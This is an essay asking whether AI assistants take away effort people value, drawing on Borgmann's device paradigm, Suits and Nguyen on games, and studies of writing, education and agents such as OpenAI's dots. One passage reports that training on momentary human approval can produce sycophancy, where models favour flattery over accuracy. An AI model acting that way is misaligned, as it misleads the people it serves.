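# Should AI Assistants Remove Effort That People Value?

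## What are AI assistants built to do, and what is the worry about effort?

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, is a general-purpose AI system that answers requests and carries out tasks for a user. Companies build and sell assistants largely to save people effort, meaning the mental or physical exertion that a task takes. People are usually glad of this, but they also value some of the effort in their lives, such as writing a letter to a friend or a program for fun, and assistants can now take over much of that too.

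Valued effort is effort that a person cares about for more than its immediate result. Someone may knit a jumper, for example, even though buying one would usually be cheaper and easier. Unwanted effort is effort that a person would gladly skip if the result stayed the same. For most people, this includes copying an address into a third form. Whether effort is valued or unwanted depends on the person and the occasion, so a list of tasks cannot separate the two. An accountant may enjoy a tax return that a client dreads, and someone who loves cooking dinner on Saturday may resent it on Tuesday. Some valued effort builds skill, which grows with practice and can fade without it, but people also value effort that teaches them nothing new.

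Both kinds of effort can occur in one small task. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026), an experiment on alerts in a time-critical task, one assistant left people to work out what parts of its messages referred to. Participants rated that assistant's helpfulness about the same throughout the session, while their ratings of a baseline assistant fell. They also found the task no more demanding or frustrating, although the researchers had expected the extra interpretation to feel like a burden. The researchers distinguish inferences that people find worthwhile from omissions that people feel get in their way. They measured only some of the possible drawbacks, and working out what an alert refers to is very different from writing a letter. Still, the result counts against the assumption that people always want the assistant to do as much as possible.

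### What assistants can do in late 2026

Early chatbots gave advice and left the user to act on it. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes how OpenAI's products came to do more of the work for users. ChatGPT began by answering questions, and ChatGPT Work then took on long-running jobs across a user's apps and files. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called "dots". An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing a file or sending a message, as well as writing replies. Dots keep working after the user has closed the chat. Each one works on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web, and users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps.

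A dot sometimes acts before anyone asks it to. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) describes how it reads through the connected apps in the background, looking for ways to help. One early tester had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice, and sent it once he approved. He could have said no, but only after the dot had done the work. People probably don't mind having an invoice written for them, but being asked only afterward matters more for work they would rather do themselves.

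The model behind the first dots, GPT-6 Astra, works directly inside software. Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a demonstration in which it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI reports that the model can draft a tax return from a W-2, the form US employers use to report wages.

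AI agents perform unevenly on demanding work. OpenAI tested agents on its own staff's work in *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, they finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but they failed at 75% of the complex coding tasks for running models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in November that abilities relevant to AI research and development "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models' judgement lags behind, however, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). When the research group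 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it sets for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Most of the effort that people value in daily life goes into much smaller tasks, which assistants are usually able to do.

Companies market AI assistants mainly as a way to avoid effort. *ChatGPT can now finish what you started* (Sood, 2026) summed up the promise of ChatGPT Work as automating hours of "busywork" with a single request, a word that implies nobody wants to do the work. When Google extended free access to its Tasks feature to six countries, it spoke of getting things done "on your behalf" (Woodward, 2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*). OpenAI goes further on the Japanese launch page for its AI agents, *dots のご紹介* (2026), where it says the real value of a dot comes when finished work arrives before the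 user has thought of asking for it, as if the user had finished it personally. Dots are only for paying customers so far, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters to expect a version "for billions of people someday", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). Meta plans to fund its free agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions, which gives the company a direct interest in how many transactions the agent completes.

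### How human approval shapes an assistant

Training matters here as much as marketing. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual training procedure.

1. Developers pre-train a large language model on an enormous collection of text and other material.
2. They collect human judgements of answers. A person might read two replies to the same request and mark the better one.
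3. They train a second model, the preference model, on these judgements. It learns to predict how people would judge an answer that nobody has yet rated.
4. They train the first model further, a stage known as fine-tuning. The model produces answers, the preference model scores them, and the score serves as a reward: training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Suppose a student types in an algebra problem and the model produces two responses, a complete solution and a hint. A judge may well prefer the solution because it is correct and leaves nothing to do. If most judges choose that way, the preference model will score complete solutions higher, and the assistant will offer them more often. The data won't include how the student does on an exam a month later unless someone finds out and adds it.

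The judge in this example has recorded an immediate preference, which is what a person chooses or approves of at the moment of a request. A reflective preference is what a person would want after informed thought about their own life. The two usually agree, but where they differ, the training data mostly record immediate preferences. Sharma and colleagues note that most preference datasets capture short-term preferences, so an assistant optimised on them may fail to serve people's long-term interests. They also note that human feedback can encourage sycophancy, the tendency of models to put agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy.

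The procedure does not inherently favour less effort, since a judge who wants a hint will reward a hint. But while reading a response, the judge can see the effort it saves and not whether a skill later fails to develop. Developers now also train on synthetic data generated from written specifications or "constitutions" that set out how a model should behave, and these could include an instruction to care about what a student learns. But according to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still has a central role.

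Alignment is AI researchers' term for making a system act as intended. The alignment target is whatever the system is meant to serve, such as a user's instructions, preferences or wellbeing, or a set of social norms. A developer can unintentionally train a system towards a different target from the one they have in mind. For example, a company may want its assistant to improve people's lives, but train it by rewarding each answer that pleased someone at the time.

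### The worry and the obvious reply

The worry is that AI assistants will remove effort people value along with effort they don't want. Developers design assistants to reduce work, and train them partly on approval that people give before they can see what they have lost by accepting help. Each choice to accept help may be reasonable, but the loss may show only later or after many such choices: an ability that has faded, a hobby that leaves the person nothing to do, a friend who gets well-phrased messages that took no thought. The philosopher Albert Borgmann made a related complaint about technological convenience in general. Approval in the moment may also fail to warn of harm, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to some conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or leading them away from their own values.

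The obvious reply is that most saved effort is a gain. Few people who own a washing machine miss scrubbing sheets, and time saved on forms can go to something better. In *From Efficiency to Meaning* (2026), a study of how adolescents imagine AI in managing their health, participants valued efficiency because it gave them back time and energy for meaningful activities, and they wanted AI to complement human experience, not replace it. OpenAI similarly argues that, with dots, bold projects people lacked the time or support to attempt come to seem feasible. Even losing a skill may do no harm. Sharma and colleagues, who do have concerns about assistants, give the example of a person who loses the ability to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation, and they do not regard that person as less in charge of their life.

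This reply is strong, and it is probably right about most of what people ask assistants to do. But it relies on a distinction between chores and the activities people want time for. Saving time on chores is worthwhile because of what people do with that time, and the same assistant is available during those activities too. The adolescents in the study could distinguish the low-effort tasks they wanted to shorten from the activities they wanted more time for, but an assistant has to do so from a request of perhaps a dozen words.

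### Four test cases

When a pipe bursts, a householder may have to file an insurance claim for a ruined floor and some furniture. The form asks for a policy number, dates, a description of the damage and the price of each item. An assistant with access to the householder's email and photographs could find the policy, match receipts to pictures, fill in the form and submit it once the householder approved. Something similar already happens. According to Newsroom America, the journalist Casey Newton had a dot help with an insurance broker's document, and it found the lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents. The householder might understand less about what the policy covers, which could matter if the insurer disputes the claim. Someone who only glances at the finished form may also approve a mistake. But it is hard to think of anyone who would miss doing the work itself.

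A woman who has never given a speech has to speak for five minutes at her sister's wedding. An AI assistant could suggest a structure, tighten her draft, or write the whole speech from a few facts. InsideHook's *The "Agony" or ChatGPT* (2026) describes a real case. Sarah Roth, a 30-year-old from Minnesota, wanted to tell the story from the point of view of her sister's dog but couldn't see how to make it work. ChatGPT wrote a full speech, and she used most of it word for word. She considers the toast hers because "it was all my ideas first". It went down very well, although a few people gave her odd looks when they heard about the help. Her sister had also used ChatGPT, to organise her vows.

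David Murray, who runs the Professional Speechwriters Association, regards this as cheating. He thinks a family asks a relative to speak because it wants that relative to sit and think hard about the couple: "The more agony goes in, the more beauty comes out." Murray has a professional stake, as the article points out, and the guests' reaction to Roth's toast is some evidence against his claim that agony produces beauty. Blashki (2026), in *Don't let AI give your eulogy*, however, recalls a colleague's retirement speech that was beautifully written, generous, well paced and "utterly lifeless", though one listener's impression cannot show that AI was the reason. The sister might lose the evening of thinking about her, whether or not she could hear the difference. The speaker might lose something too. Roth describes herself as creative with words and says that she now relies heavily on the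 chatbot.

A teacher sets twenty algebra exercises for the weekend. An AI assistant could solve them all, with working, before the student had copied out the first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, so school algebra is no challenge for it. The assistant could also check the student's own attempts, or give only a hint. The teacher doesn't need the answers and very likely has them already. Solving the exercises for the student saves them a weekend of work if the goal is a completed sheet, but it fails if the goal is for the student to learn algebra. The student may care only about the sheet on Sunday night and then care about the algebra in June, or may never care about algebra. Some of the effort may not even help the student learn, such as an hour spent stuck on a misprint.

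A hobbyist has been programming a small game at weekends for most of a year. It has four levels, a jump that does not feel right and a bug that sometimes drops the player through the floor. No one is waiting for it and it will never make money. An assistant could fix the bug, draw the artwork, or build the whole game from a description in an afternoon. The hobbyist might then have a better game but lose a weekend pastime, the satisfaction of finding the bug after three evenings, or the sense that the game is their own work. Hobbyists who value different things might make the same request to fix the bug. One loves designing levels and puts up with the programming, another has little interest in levels and programs for the puzzle of it, and a third mostly wants a child to be able to play the game by Sunday.

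## What is the device paradigm, and does it fit AI assistants?

In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), the philosopher Albert Borgmann argued that modern technology gives people the goods they want but takes away the activities that used to come with them. He called this pattern the device paradigm. His examples included central heating, frozen dinners and television. Several writers have since applied the theory to AI.

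### Things and devices

The chapter *The Difference Between Things and Devices* (Borgmann, 1984) starts with the problem of keeping warm. In Montana a century earlier, people had to fell trees, split logs, haul and stack the wood, and build a fire each morning. Some rooms still stayed cold, and a careless person could burn the house down. With central heating, people only have to set a thermostat. Borgmann calls a good "available" when people can have it instantly, everywhere, safely and easily.

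Borgmann calls the stove a thing and the heating system a device. A thing is inseparable from its surroundings and from what people do with it. A family gathered around the stove as well as using it for warmth. The mother built the fire, the children kept the firebox full and the father cut the wood. They learned skills and had daily tasks to keep up with. A device supplies one good and relieves people of everything else. Borgmann calls that good the commodity and informally defines it as what the device is there for, such as warmth from a heating system or music from a stereo. The machinery is whatever produces the commodity. It requires no skill, strength or attention from its users, and over time it tends to shrink or disappear from view.

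Engineers can change the machinery completely while the commodity stays the same. Television sets went from tubes to transistors to silicon chips, and viewers simply got a better picture. Most users don't know how the machinery works. Borgmann did not think more education would solve this, because a person who understands a microchip still cannot mend it or work on it by hand.

### Focal practices and what Borgmann proposed

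Borgmann contrasts consuming commodities with focal practices, which are regular activities that demand skill and attention and give a life its centre. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Albert Borgmann (1937-2023)* traces the term to *focus*, the Latin word for hearth. Running and the shared family meal are two of his favourite examples. He thought people could often say during such a practice that there was nowhere they would rather be, no one they would rather be with and nothing they would rather do, and that they would remember it well.

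Focal practices may involve tedium and discomfort, and Borgmann did not believe that their value lay in a state of mind. He imagined a jogger who loves running in the mountains near her home and gets a job offer elsewhere. The new employer offers her a perfect simulator of her mountain run, complete with the smell of pines and fresh air on her face. Borgmann held that the simulated run would differ profoundly from the real one, even if it felt the same. She could start and stop it at will, without driving to the mountains or putting up with the weather, and it would have no connection to the rest of her life.

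Borgmann distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as the effort of cooking for friends. He did not want people to give up devices, and he thought technology had done enormous good by removing bad burdens. He believed rich countries had largely finished this work by about 1950, and that technology then provided more trivial conveniences. In a later review of *What Things Do* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he described the consequences of the whole pattern as "initially beneficial but increasingly debilitating".

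Borgmann's remedy was to treat devices as means and to protect time and space for focal practices. At home this could mean regular family dinners and a television in the basement. In public life he wanted governments to support sports fields, jazz festivals and, more controversially, religious celebrations. Technology could serve these practices too. *Nemt, bekvemt og meningsløst* (Aagaard, 2024), a Danish introduction to Borgmann's thought, mentions his example of the modern running shoe and adds the induction hob, which still leaves the cook with plenty to do. Borgmann admitted that his proposals might look like "pretty weak tea" beside problems such as climate change and inequality.

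### The argument in four steps

Borgmann's case against unlimited convenience comes down to four claims:

1. A device separates a good from the activity that used to produce it.
2. Some of the goods that people found in the activity do not survive the separation.
3. People who have the device come to judge it, and the old activity, by the commodity alone.
4. Practices therefore decay by default, without anyone deciding to give them up.

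Separation is the easiest of these to accept, at least as a description of how most people use heating or frozen food. But it comes in degrees, and it depends on the user as well as the object. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* (2026), an essay that applies Borgmann's ideas to AI, describes a mechanic who restores old cars. Most drivers experience only the speed, but the mechanic knows every part that produces it, and driving is the culmination of that work. Borgmann accepted this kind of point; according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded things and devices as the ends of a continuum.

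Whether a good survives the separation depends on the good. Warmth clearly does. The family's evenings together may also survive, since people who no longer need a fire can still play cards, although they now need another reason to sit in the same room. Borgmann's claim is most plausible for goods that consist partly in doing the activity. No machine can supply the good of having run up a mountain, because being carried to the top is a different thing. Philosophers of achievement and of games have developed this idea in more detail. Someone who thinks that only experiences matter will reject it, however, and will see nothing wrong with the jogger's simulator. Even if the idea is right, it applies only to some activities and has to be argued for each one separately.

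The claim about judgement is weaker, at least for individuals. People light fires in centrally heated houses, bake bread that they could buy and pay to run marathons. They evidently still value a fire for more than its heat. Organisations are more likely to judge a fire only by its heat, since a landlord comparing heating systems will see the fuel bill and the temperature but won't account for evenings spent around the stove.

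Aagaard explains decay by default using Borgmann's idea of thresholds. A focal practice has a high threshold because it takes skill, commitment and effort before it becomes rewarding, while watching another episode has a low one. People may therefore choose the easier activity night after night, even though they sincerely believe the harder one is better. People used to cross the threshold because they had to, since someone had to chop the wood. Exercise is now a choice for many people, as *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* points out, and an industry of gyms and marathons has grown up to help them make it.

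That industry is also evidence against the claim. Running is one of Borgmann's own examples of a focal practice, and many people took it up for pleasure after machines had taken over much of their physical labour. Practices can therefore survive the loss of their original purpose, and may even become more enjoyable. They are probably most secure among people with time and money. Michael Power objected that only the "heroic or saintly" could live as engaged a life as Borgmann imagined, because institutions outside people's control shape so much of their day. Borgmann acknowledged the pressure but insisted that people could resist it, individually and by building public places for shared activities.

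### Who did the work at the hearth?

Many critics have accused Borgmann of nostalgia. A campfire is fun today partly because nobody will freeze if it goes out. In earlier centuries, tending a fire was urgent and often miserable work, and several critics have argued that comparing the two experiences makes little sense. Borgmann did concede that people often found the extra work of a fireplace a burden, but he wrote much more about pleasures such as the smell of wood smoke.

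Borgmann's hearth was also less traditional than it sounds. Iron stoves were factory goods that spread through the northern United States between the 1820s and the 1850s and raised people's expectations of comfort. To someone used to an open fire, a stove must have looked a lot like a device. Aagaard makes a similar point about music. Borgmann considered the CD a typical device because it detaches music from live performance. But Aagaard, who grew up buying CDs, remembers the money and trouble they took, and how people learned to love a whole album because skipping tracks or changing the disc was a nuisance. Compared with streaming, the CD looks almost like a focal thing, so where people draw the line between devices and focal things may depend on when they were born.

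A more serious complaint is about who does the work. In Borgmann's own description, the mother builds the fire. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued in *More Work for Mother* (1983) that household technology often relieved men and children of their chores while leaving women with theirs. A more efficient stove meant less wood for the man to chop, but the woman still had to cook and clean, often to a higher standard than before. This partly supports Borgmann, since it shows shared work disappearing from the home. But it also shows that one person can find meaning in a practice when someone else does most of the work. Wealthier households had servants to light their fires, so they had warmth without work long before central heating. Borgmann mentions servants chiefly to point out that their employers had to deal with their moods and frailty, whereas the owner of a device does not have to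 think about anyone.

Myron Tuman made a version of this complaint against Borgmann, doubting that progressive politics could be combined with an ideal of the family gathered around the stove. Borgmann (2002), in *Response to My Readers*, replied that a family could be two women, two men or any group who had committed to a life together, and that it should still eat its meals together. He did not address who would do the cooking in that reply.

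Calling the theory nostalgic does not refute it. Borgmann said that nobody could replace the water supply with village wells, and a practice may be worth protecting now even if people once hated it. A stronger objection is that the work may fall on someone who dislikes it. A family may treasure its Sunday lunch while one member dreads the four hours of cooking, and for that person a ready meal is a relief.

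### Can devices also engage people?

Borgmann's critics have most often objected that devices can support the engagement he wanted to protect. The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek gives the fullest version of this objection in *Devices of Engagement* (2002), where he argues that Borgmann uses "engagement" in two senses. One is exertion, such as chopping wood or fetching water, and the other is absorption in something worthwhile for its own sake, such as playing the piano. Devices reduce exertion, but it does not follow that they reduce absorption. People fetched water because they needed it, so a tap serves their purpose better, whereas a car is no substitute for running because people don't run to get somewhere.

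On this view, technology threatens focal practices only indirectly, by encouraging a passive attitude or filling the time people might have spent on them. It can also make such practices possible. Verbeek points to students who move often and share houses. They have no room for an acoustic piano but can keep playing on an electronic one with headphones. A CD player lets someone compare several interpretations of Bach without finding a pianist. A microwave can even create work, because a cook who once made one meal for everyone may start preparing separate portions.

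Diane Michelfelder came to a similar conclusion by asking how people, particularly women, use devices. As Aagaard recounts, she described women in the American Midwest who used the telephone to look after one another. Borgmann accepted the point and replied that telephone calls separate people when they replace visits and letters, but bring people closer when they connect those who live far apart.

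Andrew Feenberg, another philosopher of technology, thought Borgmann had failed to distinguish between kinds of technology or to consider their social context enough. He and other critics also argued that watching some television or film could be a focal activity. Feenberg's work shows how ordinary people adapt technology to purposes its designers never intended. Borgmann praised this work highly and said such adaptation had made industrial democracies fairer and less harmful to the environment.

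His reply to Verbeek was also conciliatory. He pointed out that his 1984 book had already allowed for technology that requires skill, which he called instruments. Skiing and bicycle racing depend on manufactured equipment, but skis "do not procure but mediate engagement". To procure a good is to deliver it ready for consumption, whereas skis mediate engagement by bringing the skier into closer contact with the snow and the slope.

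Borgmann did not think Verbeek's examples showed how often devices engage people. He imagined a Dutch visitor who criticises the United States for giving too little foreign aid, and who then hears about three Americans who regularly send large cheques to Oxfam. Even if the story is true, it reveals little about the country as a whole. Likewise, the student at the electronic piano shows that devices can engage people, but not that they usually do. This is a fair point, but it applies to Borgmann too. A vivid description of a family around a stove does not show how most families lived, or how much they lost when they replaced the stove. His distinction between procuring and mediating is more useful than his claim about society as a whole, because one can apply it case by case.

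### Separating a text from the writing of it

Earlier writing technology mostly removed exertion. As Verbeek notes, people with a word processor no longer have to retype a whole text to produce a new version, but they still have to decide what to write. An AI assistant can decide that for them too, so a writer can now receive a text much as a householder receives heat.

*Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour, September 2026) calls this separation decoupling. It introduces the idea with an incident from 2022, when fans who had paid $599 for "hand-signed" copies of a book by Bob Dylan compared photographs online and found that the signatures were identical. Dylan had used an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. The signatures looked right, and were possibly neater than rushed ones, but the fans had wanted something that Dylan had signed himself.

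The paper separates three functions that the activity of writing can have:

- It can provide evidence. A carefully tailored email suggests that a student really is interested in a professor's research.
- It can form the writer. Drafting an essay develops the student's understanding, and a judge who has to give written reasons may think harder about the decision.
- It can help to constitute the text, meaning that how someone produced the text is part of what it is. Two apologies may use the same words, but only one may come from a person who thought about the hurt they had caused.

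On a purely output-oriented view, none of this matters in itself, and a text is just as good a result if a machine wrote it. That view is often correct. An insurance claim, for example, is just as valid when an assistant fills in the form. Hildebrand, in *Preserving Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI*, uses Borgmann to argue that generative AI turns inquiry into a commodity, but he admits that this causes no problem for many mental chores. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* goes further and treats writing in general as a focal practice, because words direct people's attention to the world. This seems too broad, since routine writing, such as a reminder to a plumber, does not give anyone's life a centre.

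Different people bear the losses, and they notice them at different times. Readers feel the loss of evidence almost at once, and they may feel it even when nobody has used AI, because they can no longer be sure that nobody did. The loss of formation mainly affects the writer, especially a beginner, and may take years to show. A person who receives a generated apology may not find out that it was generated until later, if at all.

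In this respect, the device paradigm fits AI assistants better than it fits central heating. Heat from a radiator is as warm as heat from a fire, and installing radiators in one house does not affect the fire next door. But if many people generate their condolence letters, readers have reason to doubt even a letter that took someone all evening to write. Borgmann's advice to protect focal practices in one's own life cannot fully solve this problem, because the value of a handwritten letter now depends partly on what other people do. Some readers clearly care whether AI helped write a message of condolence. In 2023, students at Vanderbilt University were upset to receive one, after a mass shooting at another university, with a note that ChatGPT had helped write it.

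### When institutions treat the text as the whole point

Before AI, people could rely on the same text without agreeing on why it mattered. A teacher could set an essay to teach students to reason, and a university could use it to award a grade, because writing the essay served both purposes. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour argue that AI breaks this arrangement, which they call second-order decoupling. An oral exam can restore the evidence of what a student knows, but the student no longer practises building and revising an argument on paper. A chatbot that asks probing questions might help the student learn, but it won't show the university what the student can do alone.

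They expect institutions to repair some functions and neglect others. Teachers, employers and editors urgently need reliable evidence because they have to keep making decisions. Some employers have already moved from cover letters to interviews and work trials, and at least one newsroom has told reporters to pitch their stories by phone. Those changes help the people who evaluate texts. Beginners who would have learned from writing have less influence and may not know what they are missing.

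An institution may also stop looking for value in a practice beyond the text it produces. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour compare this with Borgmann's hearth, which can look like just an inefficient source of heat once a household has radiators. Their main example is the clinical note, in which a doctor records a patient's symptoms, history and likely diagnosis. Hospitals can easily regard notes as documentation, and many now use AI scribes to produce them more efficiently. Writing a note can also be a way of reasoning, particularly for trainees, who have to combine scattered information and commit to an assessment. If a hospital defines note-writing by the record alone, it will count the scribe as a pure gain and have no reason to ask how its trainees now learn to reason this way.

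This illustrates Borgmann's third claim well, but Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour rely on an argument about medical training and do not measure whether doctors who use scribes reason worse. An experienced doctor probably learns little from writing up the fifteenth sore throat of the week, and could spend the time talking to patients. The hospital could also ask trainees to write their own notes and let senior staff use the scribe, but it would first have to recognise that the same note serves a different purpose for each group.

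The case is harder when an institution knows that the activity matters but cannot check whether it took place. A journal might want its authors to do their own thinking. But examining drafts and questioning authors takes a lot of work and still leaves doubt, so the editors may decide to judge only the finished paper. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour warn that a practical difficulty can turn into a principle in this way. Editors who cannot tell whether an author did the work may come to believe that it does not matter.

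Institutions can resist this, and Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe mathematicians who have. In September 2026, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They questioned whether a growing supply of AI solutions would sustain the training and exchange of ideas that used to come with searching for solutions. But few professions have members with as much authority to defend the less visible purposes of their work.

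### Where the theory fits assistants badly

In some uses, an AI assistant is close to a perfect device. It is quick, available almost everywhere and easy to use, and few users know how it works. OpenAI's dots can hide even the existence of a task, for example by preparing an invoice before the user remembers that it is due. Assistants do less well on Borgmann's requirement of safety. Unlike the heat from a radiator, their output can be plausible but incorrect, so a person may have to check it, which takes knowledge and attention.

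The larger difficulty is that Borgmann identifies a device's commodity by asking what the device is for, and a general-purpose assistant has no single purpose. Aagaard finds the same problem with computers and smartphones. Calling them devices explains very little, even though they seem like obvious examples, because they have so many functions and people worry about only some of them. He recommends asking instead when and how a technology interferes with a particular practice.

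In Borgmann's terms, an assistant that completes a student's algebra sheet procures the answers. If it gives only a hint, it mediates engagement, much as skis do, because the student still has to do the algebra. The machinery is equally hidden in both cases, so hidden machinery alone does not make a technology disengaging. The distinction between devices and instruments therefore applies to particular replies and uses, not to the assistant as a whole.

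An assistant can also draw people into a practice they would otherwise have avoided. Borgmann worried that devices offer a low threshold to something less rewarding. But a would-be programmer who gives up after two evenings of trying to install the right software never reaches the rewarding part. An assistant could get that person to the first working level of a game. Verbeek's students benefited similarly from their electronic pianos. The woman preparing a wedding speech might let an assistant ask her questions about her sister, and so remember things she would not have thought of alone.

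Conversation is a less clear exception. It takes attention and can be absorbing, so it hardly resembles setting a thermostat. Yet a person can spend hours talking to an assistant without getting any closer to another person or a craft. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* describes a "companion-relation", in which the technology stands in for another person or for the user, and suggests that human presence can become a commodity. Such a companion requires no social skill and carries no risk of embarrassment. Borgmann similarly did not consider online communities equal to meeting in person. He may have underestimated them, as Verbeek argued, because people use email and chat to communicate with real people. That defence does not apply to conversation with an assistant, though it may apply when the assistant helps someone write to a friend.

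The essay illustrates these uses with a bedtime story. A parent can read from a book, ask a language model for a ten-minute story and do a household chore while the child listens, or sit with the child and invent the story together, using the model to supply the next twist. The essay accepts that the last of these could become an elaborate shared practice, but doubts that the technology encourages it. This is a reasonable description of the default, since a model asked for a story normally produces a complete one. But developers chose that default. They can train an assistant to offer an opening line and ask the child what happens next, whereas a heating engineer cannot easily design a boiler that leaves the householder just the enjoyable part of the fire.

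## When is effort part of what makes an activity worthwhile?

Borgmann distinguished good burdens from bad ones. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the finished result appearing without any effort and ask what the person would lose. A householder who woke up to find an insurance claim completed and paid would probably lose nothing, but a climber who woke up on a summit would have the view and miss the climb.

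The answers point to four kinds of effort:

| Kind of effort | Why it matters | What the person would lose if the result simply appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | Only as the price of a result | Nothing they care about |
| Constitutive | The activity would not be the same activity without it | The activity itself, such as the climb |
| Formative | It builds a skill or a trait | What they would have learned or become |
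| Expressive | It shows or creates care for someone | Part of what the act would have meant or done for the relationship |

Sometimes it takes a further question to tell why someone values an effort. If a textbook's exercises completed themselves, someone learning Italian would lose both the lessons and the language. To find out which loss matters, we can imagine that the learner becomes fluent anyway. A man who only wants to talk to his in-laws would be delighted, so his effort was formative. A woman who enjoys working out the grammar would still feel that she had missed something. For expressive effort, it helps to ask whether it matters who the result is for. A grandmother may happily buy her own jumpers but want to knit one for her grandson.

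The test for constitutive effort depends on which activity a person values. Nobody can fill in a form by hand without writing, but hardly anyone cares about doing it by hand; they care about having a completed form. In contrast, people care about climbing a mountain as well as being at the top. An observer cannot always tell which activity a person values.

### Games and unnecessary obstacles

Games offer the clearest examples of constitutive effort. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has four parts, which golf illustrates:

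- The players have a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole.
- They use only the means that the rules allow, which in golf means hitting the ball with a club.
- The rules forbid more efficient means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in.
- The players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible.

An article in the New Statesman (2019) explains that golfers don't wish they could use their hands, and that a mountain climber would refuse a helicopter ride. Mitchell, in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper*, responds to critics who say Suits treats rules merely as restrictions, arguing that Suits understood that rules also create the activity. A rule against cutting across the middle of the track slows runners down, but without it they would be running a different race.

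Someone who asks an AI assistant for every answer in a crossword fills the grid but has not solved the puzzle. Help does not always defeat the purpose of a game, though, since a single answer may give a stuck person enough letters to carry on.

In *Games*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2020) develops Suits's idea by separating the goal of a game from a player's purpose in playing it. In charades, the goal is to win, but the purpose may be to have fun with friends. A player who wins by making everyone miserable has achieved the goal but not the purpose. In what Nguyen calls achievement play, people play because they value winning or what it brings, such as prize money. In striving play, they try to win because they value the struggle. The same person can do both at once, as when someone plays poker for money and enjoyment.

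Nguyen's best evidence that striving play exists comes from his racquetball matches with his wife, which he describes in *Games and the art of agency*. They are equally skilled. If a professional offered him free lessons, but not her, and he only wanted to win, he would accept. Nguyen thinks he could sensibly refuse, because the lessons would spoil their games, even though he tries wholeheartedly to win each one. He also points to "stupid games" such as Twister, in which players have to try to stay upright but have the most fun when everyone falls over.

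This matters for AI assistants because they can usually infer a user's goal from a request, but not the user's purpose in doing the activity. A player in the middle of a match sincerely wants to win, and a hobbyist hunting for a bug wants it gone, though both may be doing the activity for the effort itself.

For Nguyen, the amount of difficulty also matters, because the best moments come when a person's abilities are only just equal to the task. A climber's movements can be graceful as a solution to the particular puzzle of the rock. Spectators may admire the movements, but only the climber experiences the match between ability and task. A climb far beyond someone's ability is too hard to offer that experience, and a flight of stairs is too easy.

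Nguyen agrees with critics that Suits's definition does not cover all games, although Suits thought it did. Games of make-believe, for example, may have no obstacles. The idea also applies outside games. Nguyen values philosophy partly because he wants the truth, but he also enjoys the moment when he sees how an argument fits together. If an assistant gave him the correct answer, he would have the truth but might lose that moment.

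### Is difficulty good in itself?

Most theories of a good life include some hard work, but for different reasons. In the Harvard Gazette's *What is creativity without sweat and tears?*, the philosopher Jeff Behrends mentions several: success may be good because it is pleasant, because people want it, or because it is good to make sacrifices and then succeed, however that feels. Choosing between these theories mattered less when people had to work for most results anyway, but Behrends points out that AI makes it more realistic to have the outcome without the labour.

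The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. *The intrinsic value of achievements* (2017), a blog post about her theory, illustrates how competence rules out luck with the example of a lottery winner, who did something to bring about a very unlikely result, but not through skill. On this definition, someone who gets a finished computer game from a one-line request has not achieved much. Someone who directs an assistant through forty revisions may have, though the achievement would be designing the game, not programming it.

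Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that difficulty makes achievements valuable in themselves. She holds that what they produce, such as a cure for cancer, cannot fully explain their value. Her argument relies on a form of perfectionism, the view that it is good for people to exercise characteristic human capacities. In her view, the will is one of these capacities, and difficult activities exercise it.

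Pointless toil is a hard case for this view. Suppose an employer pays a man to carry bricks across a yard on Monday and carry them back on Tuesday. He has to force himself to keep going, but he does the job competently and the bricks end up where they should. On this view, his toil seems to be worth something in itself. Bradford could accept this and add that the boredom, the sore back and the lost days far outweigh that value.

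That reply is consistent, but it means that difficulty explains rather little. Many people would gladly spend a week climbing a mountain, but few would choose to spend one moving a heap of bricks, even though the results are about equally useful. The climber chose the obstacle and has to use judgement and skill as well as persistence. In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), the philosopher Sukaina Hirji criticises the difficulty view for focusing only on the will. She argues that achievements can express a range of human capacities, which would help to explain why an ingenious solution can be more impressive than a laborious one.

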